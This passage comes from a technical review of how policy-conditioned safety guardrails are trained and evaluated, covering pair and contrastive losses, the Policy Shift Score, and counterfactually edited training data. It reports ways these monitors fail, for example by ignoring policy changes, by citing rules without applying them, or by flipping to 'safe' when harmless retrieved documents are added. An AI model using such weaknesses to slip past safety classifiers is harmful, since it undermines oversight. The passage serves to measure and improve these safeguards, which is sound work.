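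Write the score as $a(x) + b(P)$, with $N$ for the neutral environment policy, which blocks only the slogan, and $W$ for the political news policy, which blocks only the scam. In each pair the content term cancels, so a pair loss of zero requires

$$b(N) - b(W) \geq m \quad \text{for the slogan, and} \quad b(W) - b(N) \geq m \quad \text{for the scam.}$$

Adding the two conditions gives $0 \geq 2m$, which is impossible for any positive margin. An additive score cannot get the average pair loss below $m$, the loss it would get by rating the two policies equally. To do better, the score needs a term that depends on the content and the policy *together*, such as one that is large only when the content is a slogan and the policy prohibits political content.

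If every pair flips in the same direction, a classifier can bring the pair loss to zero just by rating one policy as stricter. This shortcut can still give a low loss when the directions are mixed. If a share $p$ of the pairs (at least half) flips in one direction and the rest in the other, the lowest average pair loss for an additive score is $2m(1-p)$. With 90% of the pairs flipping the same way, this is $0.2m$, a fifth of the loss with an even split. A developer should therefore count the flips in each direction for every two policies. This matters most in the four risk categories where one of Song and colleagues' new policies is simply stricter than the other.

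The choice of pairs, rather than the pair loss, rules out the shortcut, because any loss that counts errors on both pairs will penalise it. An additive score also fails on the four cases under plain cross-entropy, where its average loss can't fall below 0.69, the loss from giving every case a probability of 0.5. A large network could still memorise which training image goes with which answer under each policy, and only a test on new images would reveal that.

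### Does cross-entropy treat each case in isolation?

Song and colleagues justify the pair loss by saying that ordinary cross-entropy makes each prompt correct "in isolation", whereas the pair loss forces a comparison. Each example does contribute its own term to the cross-entropy formula, but training does not fully isolate the examples, because both halves of a pair change the same weights.

A perfect fit under cross-entropy already puts every pair in the right order, because every block case scores above 0 and every pass case scores below it. The pairs usually reach the margin soon afterwards. With $m = 1$, the pair loss is zero whenever the guardrail gives the correct verdict a probability of at least 62% on both halves. With $m = 4$, the threshold is 88%.

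A smooth version of the pair loss makes the connection exact. The logistic pairwise loss replaces the margin with a curve:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{log}} = \log\left(1 + e^{-(s^+ - s^-)}\right)$$

It is 0.05 for a gap of 3, 0.47 for a gap of 0.5 and 0.97 for a gap of −0.5. Unlike the version with a margin, it never reaches zero, so it keeps pushing well-separated pairs apart, though more and more weakly. The cross-entropy of the two cases is the logarithm of

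$$(1 + e^{-s^+})(1 + e^{s^-}) = 1 + e^{-s^+} + e^{s^-} + e^{-(s^+ - s^-)}$$

The right-hand side is always larger than $1 + e^{-(s^+ - s^-)}$, so the cross-entropy of a pair is always larger than its logistic pair loss. Driving the cross-entropy towards zero therefore drives the pair loss towards zero too.

A pair loss can therefore help only if training stops before the model fits the data well, or if the loss improves behaviour on cases outside the training data. Both are plausible for BP-Adapt. Its second stage goes through the data once, in 120 updates of roughly 16 pairs each, at a tenth of the first stage's learning rate. That is little training for correcting a model that ignores its policy, and the toy example suggests that with cross-entropy, much of it would go into adjusting shared features.

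The case for better generalisation is less direct. Many settings of the weights will fit 1,908 pairs, and some rely on accidental features of the images. A feature that raises or lowers both scores equally doesn't reduce the pair loss, so training with this loss might favour settings that depend on the wording of the policy. A wider gap may also leave more room for error when a new policy shifts the scores. But a guardrail could widen the gap on its training policies by memorising their names, which wouldn't help with a new policy.

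We can't tell from the algebra which of these effects dominates. Song and colleagues report a large drop in performance when they remove the pair loss, but if the main benefit is speed, longer training with cross-entropy should close much of the gap. Other developers use pairs without a pair loss. *AdaGuard* (2026), a guardrail for AI agents, trains on cases in which either the policy or the agent's behaviour changes, first with a weighted likelihood of the correct answer and then with reinforcement learning.

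### When pairs teach a model to ignore the context

Cancelling shared features can also do harm. In *PairCFR*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024) argued that cross-entropy leads text classifiers trained on content pairs to rely too heavily on the edited words. For example, an editor might make a positive film review negative by replacing "good" with "terrible". A classifier that learns only these words will misread "This movie is not that good" as positive.

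Qiu and colleagues use a one-layer model in which the edited feature has opposite signs in the two versions. Increasing that feature's weight raises one score and lowers the other, as the labels require. Changing the weight on an unedited feature moves both scores the same way, so it can't separate them. They conclude that the model learns to put most of its weight on the edited feature and little on the others.

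The gradients above only partly support this. Qiu and colleagues treat minimising cross-entropy as equivalent to maximising the difference between the two probabilities, but cross-entropy also adjusts the shared features whenever the probabilities don't add up to 1. It stops adjusting them once the pair is balanced around the threshold.

Another, simpler reason is that when every example has a partner with the opposite label, each context appears equally often with both labels, so the context by itself carries no information about the answer. A classifier that gives the context no weight of its own is therefore fitting the data correctly. The context matters only in combination with the edited words, as "not" does with "good".

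A pair loss would make this worse because the shared features cancel from the start. This is partly desirable for policy pairs, which share an image, because a guardrail that treats some images as unsafe under any policy needs correcting. The image still affects the gap through features that combine it with the policy. But the other six policies in the prompt are also shared, and the pair loss hardly trains the guardrail to use them. BP-Adapt relies on its other terms to do so.

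### A contrastive remedy

Qiu and colleagues' solution is to add a contrastive loss, which acts on a model's internal representations instead of its scores. The model turns each text into a vector, and the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. For a text $i$, another text $p$ with the same label, and the texts $n$ in the batch with a different label, the loss is

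$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = -\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(i,p)/\tau}}{e^{\text{sim}(i,p)/\tau} + \sum_n e^{\text{sim}(i,n)/\tau}}$$

averaged over the possible choices of $p$. It is small when $i$ is more similar to $p$ than to any text with a different label. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar of these texts. Total training loss is a weighted average of the contrastive loss and cross-entropy.

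The edited partner of $i$ is among the texts with a different label, so the loss still trains the model to attend to the edit. The other texts differ from $i$ in nearly every way, and Qiu and colleagues show that the gradient from each comparison involves all the features of both texts. This proves that the loss can change the weights on those features, but not that the resulting weights are useful. Qiu and colleagues describe it as a proof that the contrastive loss makes models use a broader range of features, but that claim depends on the experiments.

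They trained four language models with 110 to 250 million parameters on human-edited film reviews and on sentence pairs for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence supports, contradicts or is unrelated to another. The table gives average accuracy for the smallest model, BERT, on test sets from other sources. The first row shows its accuracy after training on an equal number of unedited examples.

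| Training data | Loss | Sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited examples | cross-entropy | 85.4 | 52.4 |
| Pairs, shuffled | cross-entropy | 86.3 | 52.7 |
| Pairs, partners in the same batch | cross-entropy | 86.6 | 53.5 |
| Pairs, shuffled | both | 87.2 | 54.2 |
| Pairs, partners in the same batch | both | 87.7 | 55.6 |

The contrastive loss adds one or two points, and placing partners in the same batch adds up to about one and a half. These gains are modest, but they are averages over ten training runs for sentiment and seven for inference, and the other models mostly show the same pattern. One exception is T5 on the inference task, where batching partners together without the contrastive loss slightly reduced accuracy.

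A diagnostic inference test with many negations gives the clearest sign of neglected context. BERT's accuracy on it fell from 41% with unedited examples to 35% with shuffled pairs, then rose to 39% with the full method. RoBERTa's accuracy went from 52% to 46% and then to 55%. Editors probably often reversed a label by adding or removing a negation, so a model that overreacts to edited words would do badly on this test. But RoBERTa had already recovered to 54% when its pairs shared a batch under plain cross-entropy, so the contrastive loss accounts for little of its recovery.

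More varied edits also helped. When Qiu and colleagues increased the number of edited versions of each inference example from one to four, T5's average accuracy on the outside test sets rose from 58.6% to 64.5%. That gain may partly reflect the size of the training set, which also more than doubled. But the set with four edits had only 8,300 examples, and it still did better than 20,000 unedited examples, which gave 61.2%.

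These models are far smaller than the guardrails in BP-Adapt, and all the pairs are content pairs. The results still suggest that a developer who adds a pair loss should check whether the guardrail has become worse at reading the parts of the input that its pairs never change.

### Pulling together instead of pushing apart

Researchers have since used contrastive losses to train guardrails, but for a different purpose. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) wanted a guardrail to recognise the same danger in different formats. They took 1,000 safety cases and produced versions of each in up to five formats, including a user's prompt, a conversation and a log of an AI agent using tools. This gave them 8,482 examples.

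Their contrastive loss pulls together versions of the same case that have the same label and pushes apart versions that have different labels or come from different cases. Same-label versions of a case are closer to the paraphrase pairs of the previous section than to boundary pairs. The dataset also contains safe and unsafe logs for the same underlying cases, but these aren't minimal edits, and the batches are built around versions with the same label.

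Besides the contrastive loss, the training objective includes an ordinary classification loss and a term that corrects overconfidence. Pham and colleagues tested their 0.6-billion-parameter model on one benchmark of agent logs and two benchmarks with unseen policies. Average F1 was 68.7%, and it fell by 20.5 points without the contrastive loss. Part of this drop seems to come from the confidence term, which works badly without the contrastive loss. When that term is removed from both versions, the contrastive loss raises average F1 by 13.5 points.

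The effect is still large, and the representations changed as intended. With the contrastive loss, the nearest other input was a version of the same case for 43% of development set inputs, compared with 18% without it.

However, pushing opposites apart probably contributed little to the gain. Pham and colleagues also tried consistency regularisation, which normally just penalises a model for treating two versions of the same case differently. Its average F1 was 68.4%, almost the same as the contrastive loss. A triplet loss, which requires an example to be closer by some margin to a matching example than to a non-matching one, reached 69.1%. Of the alternatives, it is the most similar to BP-Adapt's pair loss, but its lead is too small to mean much. *UNIGUARD* is therefore good evidence for training on matched examples, but only weak evidence for a loss that separates boundary pairs.

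Separating two representations also doesn't guarantee that the classifier will label them differently, because the final layer could give no weight to the direction in which they differ. Both contrastive methods therefore keep a classification loss.

### Comparing two answers to one input

Preference optimisation looks even more like a pair loss because its formula compares a better item with a worse one, but both items are answers to the same input. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) used it in *GuardReasoner* to train a guardrail that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

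Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on about 127,000 examples with written reasoning. They then had it answer each training input several times and kept the inputs that produced both correct and incorrect answers, which they regard as cases near the decision boundary. For each of these, the loss compares one correct answer $r^+$ with one incorrect answer $r^-$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\alpha \log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(r^+)}{p_{\text{ref}}(r^+)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(r^-)}{p_{\text{ref}}(r^-)}\right)$$

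Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen reference model, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss ties the new model to it. The weight $\alpha$ is larger for inputs with more incorrect answers.

If the answers were verdicts without reasoning, the difference inside the brackets for an input that the guardrail should block would be $\beta(s - s_{\text{ref}})$, where $s$ is the guardrail's block score and $s_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference score of 0, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy multiplied by $\alpha$. Preference optimisation of a verdict is therefore much closer to label training than to a pair loss. The main difference from label training is that it rewards improvement over the reference model. A guardrail whose score on a violation rises from −3 to −1 has a loss of only 0.13 before weighting, even though it still lets the violation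 through. Choosing inputs on which the model already gives both verdicts limits this problem, because their scores tend to start near the threshold.

*GuardReasoner*'s largest model, with 8 billion parameters, beat Llama Guard 3 by 20.8 F1 points on average across 13 benchmarks. That comparison tests the whole training method, including the reasoning data, so it doesn't show how much the preference stage contributed.

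The method of choosing inputs would also work poorly for policy pairs. A guardrail that ignores its policy might block the anatomical drawing every time, under both the medical and the children's policies. All its answers under the medical policy would then be wrong, and the filter would discard the case because there would be no correct answer to prefer. Liu and colleagues partly address this by collecting answers from several models trained on different subsets of the data, but that won't help if all of them ignore the policy. A pair loss can still use the case, because it needs only the model's two scores and their correct order.

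## Measuring whether a classifier follows a changed rule

A guardrail's verdicts should be consistent, staying the same when the policy changes in an irrelevant way, such as in the order of its rules. They should also be responsive, changing when the rule that decides the case changes. A guardrail can have either property without the other, so developers need to measure both.

### Consistent but unresponsive, and the reverse

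A guardrail that blocks everything is consistent but doesn't respond to policy changes. *Jev-Guard* (2026) reports a milder version of this fault in a guardrail that checks the actions of AI agents. In one case, the agent's action was to keep analytics data for 90 days, which the policy allowed. When the researchers cut the limit to 30 days, the action became a violation, but the guardrail still judged it compliant. Keeping the data for 14 days complied with both versions of the policy, yet the guardrail's separate safety verdict was wrongly "unsafe" both times.

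In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) measured both properties on the same text models. To test responsiveness, they took cases that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, so that the correct verdict became "safe". To test consistency, they shuffled the list of rules and counted how often the verdict stayed the same.

| Model | Verdict became "safe" after the deletion | Same verdict after shuffling |
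|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 80% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 82% | 89% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 36% | 87% |

DynaGuard, a guardrail built for custom policies, was more consistent than Qwen3-4B run without reasoning but only slightly more than half as responsive. Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning for policies had weakened the ability to reason about them. One fine-tuned model is weak evidence for that conclusion, especially since DynaGuard and Qwen3-4B differ in size.

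Li and colleagues' own guardrail, also called LPG, has to cite the number of any rule it finds broken, which should tie its verdicts to the policy. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* by replacing the broken rule with a permissive counterpart and leaving everything else unchanged. LPG changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases, although it cited the position of the governing rule 91 to 95% of the time. A guardrail can evidently cite the right rule without applying it, so the category number that Song and colleagues' guardrail prints after a block doesn't prove that the policy text determined the verdict.

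Verdicts can also change when they probably shouldn't. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) tested models on the 57 rules in OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The models flagged violations of a rule less often when it appeared among the other rules than when it appeared alone. Some of this difference could be legitimate, because one rule can qualify another. But a guardrail whose prompt contains seven policies could easily have the same problem.

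A guardrail that labels everything "safe" can do well on both of Li and colleagues' tests, because shuffling never changes its verdict and "safe" is always the right answer after the violated rule is deleted. A better test of responsiveness has to check the verdict both before and after the change.

### The Policy Shift Score

The Policy Shift Score (PSS), which Song and colleagues introduced, gives credit for a change of policy only if the guardrail is right on both sides of it. The calculation starts by grouping test cases that have the same image and the same target risk category, such as nudity or privacy. The flip pairs are all the pairs of cases within a group that have opposite correct answers. If group $k$ has $F_k$ flip pairs, and the guardrail gives the right verdict on both halves of $R_k$ of them, the group's score is $R_k / F_k$. PSS is the plain average over the $n$ groups that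 contain at least one flip pair:

$$\text{PSS} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{R_k}{F_k}$$

Take the anatomical drawing under four policies. The social-media and family-safe policies block it, while the medical policy and a lenient policy for creative communities pass it. Suppose a guardrail gets three of these right but wrongly blocks the drawing under the creative policy. The four flip pairs then come out as follows:

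| | Medical (correctly passed) | Creative (wrongly blocked) |
|---|---|---|
| Social media (correctly blocked) | credit | no credit |
| Family-safe (correctly blocked) | credit | no credit |

The guardrail's accuracy is 75%, but its score for the group is 50%.

A quicker way to get the same number is to multiply the share of a group's block cases that the guardrail gets right by the share of its pass cases that the guardrail gets right. This works because every block case in the group forms a pair with every pass case. In the example, the score is 100% × 50%.

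A guardrail that always blocks has a PSS of 100% × 0%, or zero. But on a test set with equal numbers of block and pass cases, its precision is 50% and its recall is 100%, so its F1 is about 67%. Always passing also gives a PSS of zero, while tossing a fair coin for each case gives 25% on average. A guardrail with an accuracy near 50% and a PSS well below 25% must therefore give the same verdict on both sides of most flips.

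### How existing systems scored

PolicyShiftBench has two splits of 1,000 test cases, each with 500 block cases and 500 pass cases. The Adaptive split uses policies that were also used to train Song and colleagues' own guardrail, while the Shift split uses held-out policies. The other systems didn't train on this dataset, so a difference between their results on the two splits reflects the difficulty of the cases more than the novelty of the policies.

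The table gives Song and colleagues' results for some of the systems, as percentages. Accuracy, F1 and the last column are averages over the two splits. The two crude strategies are there for comparison.

| System | Accuracy | F1 | PSS, Adaptive | PSS, Shift | PSS, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always block | 50 | 67 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4 | 19.6 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
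| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9 | 61.0 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 52.2 | 59.2 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 39.8 | 25.7 | 11.8 | 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 62.1 | 49.4 | 32.1 | 22.6 | 27.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 42.7 | 48.4 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 74.2 | 70.6 | 45.4 | 55.9 | 50.6 |

F1 is misleading here. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small general-purpose model, has a higher F1 than GPT-5.4, but its PSS is almost zero. Its accuracy and F1 on the Adaptive split imply that it blocked about 97% of both the cases it should have blocked and those it should have passed. Llama Guard 4 made the opposite mistake and blocked only about 11% of all cases. Qwen and Llama Guard differ by 41 points in F1 but by less than a point in PSS, and neither responds much to the policy.

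GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview clearly use the policy, though both lean towards passing cases. The same arithmetic suggests that GPT-5.4 caught about 44% of violations and wrongly blocked about 9% of permitted cases. Both models could still improve a lot. Song and colleagues don't give a PSS for people, but if their reviewers' errors were independent, an accuracy of about 90% would mean getting both sides of a flip right roughly 80% of the time.

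Reasoning before answering raised Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's average PSS from 18.6% to 29.8%, but increased its time per decision from about a tenth of a second to 13 seconds. The results for reasoning models need some caution. The smaller Qwen3.5-4B with reasoning has a reported accuracy of 64.3% and an F1 of 37.9% on the Adaptive split, but on 1,000 balanced cases, that accuracy would guarantee an F1 of at least 44%. One possible explanation is that the scoring left out some unreadable answers.

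Newer models exist than the ones Song and colleagues tested, but nobody seems to have published PolicyShiftBench scores for them. The nearest evidence is for text. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a conversation and a policy and asked which rules the conversation broke. GPT-5.5 did best, finding exactly the right set of rules in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone, 35.3% when some rules created exceptions or conditions for others, and 12.9% when the policy also used invented concepts. These percentages aren't comparable with PSS, because naming every broken rule is harder than deciding whether to block, but they suggest that unfamiliar rules remain difficult for newer models.

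### What PSS leaves out

PSS counts only groups that contain a flip. If every policy in the test blocks an image, a guardrail can pass that image every time without lowering its PSS. Song and colleagues also report accuracy and F1, which do count such errors.

PSS also gives every group equal weight, however many cases it contains. Suppose a guardrail gets both cases right in each of two small groups, then blocks everything in a third group with eight block cases and eight pass cases. The group scores are 100%, 100% and 0%, so the guardrail's PSS is 67%. Its accuracy is 60%, because it was right on 12 of 20 cases.

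PSS is supposed to be stricter than accuracy, and within any single group it is never higher, because the product of two shares can't exceed the smaller one and accuracy always lies between them. Across groups, PSS can exceed accuracy only because of the weighting or the omission of groups without a flip. For example, the larger of Song and colleagues' own guardrails has a PSS of 70.4% and an accuracy of 69.9% on held-out policies.

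The formula requires the correct answers in a pair to differ, but it doesn't require the target category's policy to differ. Nudity, privacy and text in images each have only one held-out policy, and they account for 294 of the 1,000 cases in the Shift split. If two such cases in the same group have opposite answers, the cause must be a policy for another category. Such a pair still tests whether the guardrail reads its policies, but it doesn't test a change to the target category's rule.

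The scores are also less precise than 2,000 cases might suggest. Song and colleagues reran many of the models and mostly got nearly identical results, but every rerun used the same images, and the Shift split has only 152. If each image were one independent trial, a PSS near 50% would have a standard error of about 4 points, so a gap of a few points between two systems is weak evidence that one is better.

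A more basic problem is that a guardrail can raise its PSS just by judging how strict a policy sounds, unless enough pairs flip in opposite directions. PSS doesn't measure how many do.

Sadhu and colleagues built a text test that prevents the shortcut. Each item combines two rules with two scenarios, so that each rule is broken in exactly one scenario and each scenario breaks exactly one rule. For example, one rule might require a company to delete data within 30 days, and the other to keep it for at least 90. A company that deletes data after 20 days breaks only the 90-day rule, and one that deletes it after 120 days breaks only the 30-day rule. A classifier therefore can't predict the answer from the rule alone or the scenario alone.

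A model gets credit for an item only if it is right about all four combinations, which would happen 6.25% of the time by guessing. LPG got credit for 1.0% of the 200 items. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard got at most 0.5%, but they work from fixed categories, so they were unlikely to do well. A general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters scored zero when it had to answer in one token, but about 74% on a sample of 40 items when it could reason first. Because that sample is small and used a single prompt, the result mainly shows that the test is solvable. Song and colleagues' guardrails also decide in their first token, and a crossed test with images would show whether they combine the rule with the picture or rely on how strict the rule sounds.

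### Verdicts that change when they shouldn't

PSS measures responsiveness, so it doesn't detect a guardrail that changes its verdict when someone merely rewords the policy. Measuring consistency requires pairs of cases with the *same* correct answer.

She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, did this with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up relevant documents and adds them to the user's question. A guardrail that screens the question may then receive the documents too. Harmless documents shouldn't affect whether the question is harmful. The flip rate is the share of cases in which they change the guardrail's verdict $g$ anyway:

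$$\text{FR} = \frac{\left|\{x : g(x) \neq g(x_{\text{RAG}})\}\right|}{N}$$

where $x_{\text{RAG}}$ is the question with the documents added and $N$ is the number of questions. Lower is better, whereas a responsive guardrail *should* change its verdict on every flip pair in PolicyShiftBench.

The flip rate can be computed without correct answers, so it is easy to use on large amounts of data. She and colleagues point out that it doesn't measure accuracy. A guardrail that always blocks has a perfect flip rate of zero, but its PSS is also zero. The two measures are therefore most useful together. A developer could calculate a flip rate for reworded policies in the same way as for added documents.

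Researchers tested three versions of Llama Guard and two gpt-oss models on 6,795 harmful questions, each with five passages from Wikipedia. As input guards, the models changed their verdict in 10.9% of cases on average, ranging from 3% to 24%. As output guards judging replies to the same questions, they changed it in 8.4% of cases.

About 72% of the input guards' flips replaced a right answer with a wrong one, as did 64% of a sample of 150 output flips that the researchers labelled by hand. Llama Guard 4, the least consistent input guard, changed its verdict on 24% of the harmful questions. Of those changes, 90% were errors, so the added text made it miss about 19 more harmful questions in every 100.

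On 1,569 harmless questions, the input guards changed their verdict about 14% of the time, but only a third of those changes were errors. Encyclopedia text seems to push guardrails towards "safe", which makes them more accurate on harmless questions and less accurate on harmful ones. Adding a single document was enough to cause most of the flips, so the amount of text mattered little. Random documents also caused many flips, so the guardrails weren't just reacting to relevant information about a dangerous subject.

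She and colleagues tried two simple remedies. More reasoning lowered the larger gpt-oss model's flip rate by only about 0.5 points as an input guard and 1.5 points as an output guard. A prompt that told the guardrails to ignore retrieved documents reduced flips for three of the five input guards, but for four of the five, it increased the share of flips that were errors.

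## Evidence from minimally edited examples under a fixed rule

Researchers were training classifiers on boundary pairs years before guardrails could take a policy as input. The early experiments used content pairs under a single fixed rule, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. Except for PairCFR, which added a contrastive loss, these experiments changed only the training data and kept an ordinary loss, so they test the value of the pairs but not of a pair loss.

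### Editing texts until the label flips

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, started with 2,500 film reviews from IMDb. They hired online workers to turn each positive review into a negative one, or the reverse, while keeping it coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Workers spent about five minutes on each revision and earned $0.65 for it. The originals and revisions together are called counterfactually augmented data. Workers also edited examples for natural language inference, rewriting one of two sentences so that the relation between them changed.

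The training set had 1,707 original reviews and one revision of each. The table gives percentage accuracy for two of the five types of model: a linear classifier that works from word frequencies, and BERT, a pretrained language model.

| Training reviews | Linear, original test | Linear, revised test | BERT, original test | BERT, revised test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
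| 1,700 revisions | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both (3,400) | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

The linear classifier trained on originals did no better than chance on the revised reviews. It had learned to associate "horror" with negative reviews and "romantic" with positive ones, although both words describe a genre. Editors did not change such words, so the words appear about equally often with both labels in the combined data and no longer predict either one. BERT had less to gain because it already relied less on these words.

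The last row is the fair comparison because it has as many reviews as the combined set. Replacing half of the originals with revisions lowered the score on the original test by one or two points and raised it on the revised test by 9 points for BERT and 33 points for the linear model.

However, the same group of workers also wrote the revised test reviews, so some of this gain could come from learning how those workers write. BERT can tell a revision from an original 77% of the time. Text from other sources is a better test. On Amazon reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews, BERT trained on the combined data beat BERT trained on 3,400 originals by 5.1, 3.6 and 4.1 points. The other four model types also improved on all three sources, with one small exception.

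### Using edited examples as a test

The following year, *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed similar edits for testing instead of training. A contrast set is a group of slightly altered versions of one test example, most of which have a different correct answer. Experts on each of ten datasets, often the people who had built it, wrote the edits, most of which took one to three minutes. They worked without looking at any model's answers, so that the edits wouldn't target one model's weaknesses.

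Gardner and colleagues also introduced a stricter measure called contrast consistency, which gives credit for a set only if the model gets the original and every altered version right. The table gives percentages for three of the tasks.

| Task | Original test | Edited examples | Contrast consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
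| Statements about two photographs | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |

Consistency isn't comparable across tasks, because larger sets give a model more chances to fail. The drop in accuracy is easier to interpret. On film reviews, the researchers themselves scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions, so harder questions alone don't explain the drop there. But their own score fell by almost 7 points on one of the other three tasks they tried.

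The Policy Shift Score applies the same idea to changes of policy. On both measures, a failure shows that the model has put the boundary in the wrong place, but as Gardner and colleagues point out, a pass doesn't show that the boundary is right, because no set of edits covers every way of crossing it.

Content pairs that make a good test don't necessarily make good training data. The argument for training on them is that a minimal edit isolates the feature that decides the label, so a model trained on both versions learns to use that feature instead of accidental ones. The model should then do well on new data, because the deciding feature stays the same across sources while accidental features vary. Each step has some evidence, but the evidence is weaker for the later steps.

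### Does the edit isolate the decisive feature?

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues tested this in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) by corrupting training reviews. They substituted random words for either the words editors had changed or the words editors had left alone, then trained classifiers on the results.

Corrupting the edited words lowered a linear classifier's accuracy by about 11 points on film reviews and by 28.7 points on Yelp. Corrupting the unedited words lowered it by about 10 points on film reviews but raised it by 1.5 points on Yelp. The unedited words had apparently helped the classifier only because of accidental patterns in film reviews. The researchers didn't find the same pattern when they chose the important words automatically, so the human editors had probably identified something real.

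The result for BERT is less clear. Its accuracy on Yelp fell by 31.4 points when the edited words were random, but it also fell by 13.6 points when the unedited words were random instead. Some of the second drop may come from training on text that is mostly nonsense, but the unedited words could also have contained useful information.

An edit also shows only one of many ways to change the label. When two workers revised the same film review, the places both changed were only about a quarter of the places either changed. For the longest reviews, the overlap was 16%. Long reviews express an opinion several times, so workers often had to change several phrases. One worker replaced "worst" with "wildest" and also raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Many of these examples therefore change more text than a strict boundary pair would.

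Editors can also misread the original. In *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022) consider an editor who assumes the most likely context of a text, for instance that an enthusiastic review is sincere when it is sarcastic. They prove that training on such edits can leave a model dependent on features that should be irrelevant. Their proof covers only edits that keep the label, but a moderator who misses sarcasm could make the same mistake when reversing the label in a content pair. They propose giving editors several plausible contexts for each text.

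Poorly edited examples can be worse training data than unedited ones. Kaushik and colleagues (2020) tried four programs that automatically reverse the sentiment of a review. On Amazon reviews, all four types of classifier they tested did worse with each program's output than with the same amount of unedited data. Later programs produce better edits. In *CREST* (2023), adding generated edits equal to 4% of the IMDb dataset improved accuracy on every outside test set more than human edits did. Accuracy on the outside sets started to fall when the share reached 85%, but rose again when the generated edits covered the whole training set.

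### Does the model learn that feature, or only that feature?

The example of words like "horror" shows that training on pairs can stop a model from using accidental features. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) argues that it can also stop a model from using genuine features, a problem that Qiu and colleagues later tried to correct.

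One of their examples is a picture caption about a woman standing next to her two children, who are eating pizza. The caption supports the statement "The two children near the lady are eating something." An editor can reverse this by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If the editors in a dataset only change verbs, their edits don't train the model to check the number of children.

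Joshi and He formalise this with a linear model. The genuine features have a total signal strength of 1, and editors change features that carry a share $a$ of that strength. An accidental feature, also of strength 1, is useful in training but not in the test. The error is the average squared difference between the model's output and that of an ideal model, which uses all the genuine features and ignores the accidental one.

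Without edits, the model relies on both kinds of feature, and its error works out at $1/6$. With edits, it ignores everything that editors left alone, and its error is

$$\frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}$$

This is zero if the edits cover every genuine feature ($a = 1$), 0.07 if they cover three quarters of the signal, and 0.30 if they cover one quarter. Under these assumptions, paired data is worse than ordinary data when the edits cover less than half of the genuine signal. The threshold in Joshi and He's published proposition is higher, at about 77%.

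They then tested the idea on the inference examples that Kaushik and colleagues collected in 2019. They sorted the edits by type and trained RoBERTa, a stronger variant of BERT, on one type at a time, using 1,400 examples in every training set. The table shows percentage accuracy on each type of edit.

| Training data | Replaced words | Inserted words | Changed numbers | Changed negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
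| Unedited examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Pairs with replaced words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Pairs with inserted words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| Pairs with replaced phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

Training on insertions made the model more accurate on insertions but less accurate on the other three types of edit, with a 14-point drop on negation. Training on replaced phrases lowered accuracy less, probably because that category is broad enough to include some of the others. Some of these averages vary by several points between training runs, but the pattern is clear. Results were more mixed on a second dataset, of yes-or-no questions, where training on replaced words or phrases improved accuracy on several types of edit that weren't in the training pairs.

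The remedy is to use more varied edits. Joshi and He found that accuracy on an outside test set rose as they added more types of edit, with the number of examples held fixed. Qiu and colleagues also saw gains from using several different edits of each example.

*NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) relaxed the requirement that edits be minimal. Its program can rewrite more of a text as long as the result still resembles the original, and in some settings its output was better training data for sentiment than hand-made minimal edits. But looser edits also change features that don't affect the label, so the pairs are less effective at isolating the ones that do. Writing several different minimal edits of the same text would avoid this problem but take more work.

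Policy pairs probably have the same weakness, but with policy clauses instead of words. A guardrail whose training pairs change only the clauses on scams and political slogans may learn to respond to those clauses and neglect the rest.

### Does the model generalise?

For sentiment, the results on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp suggest that it does. For inference, the best-controlled comparison found no advantage. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on three sets of examples:

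- 1,700 ordinary examples
- the same 1,700 plus their edited versions, 8,300 in all
- 8,300 ordinary examples

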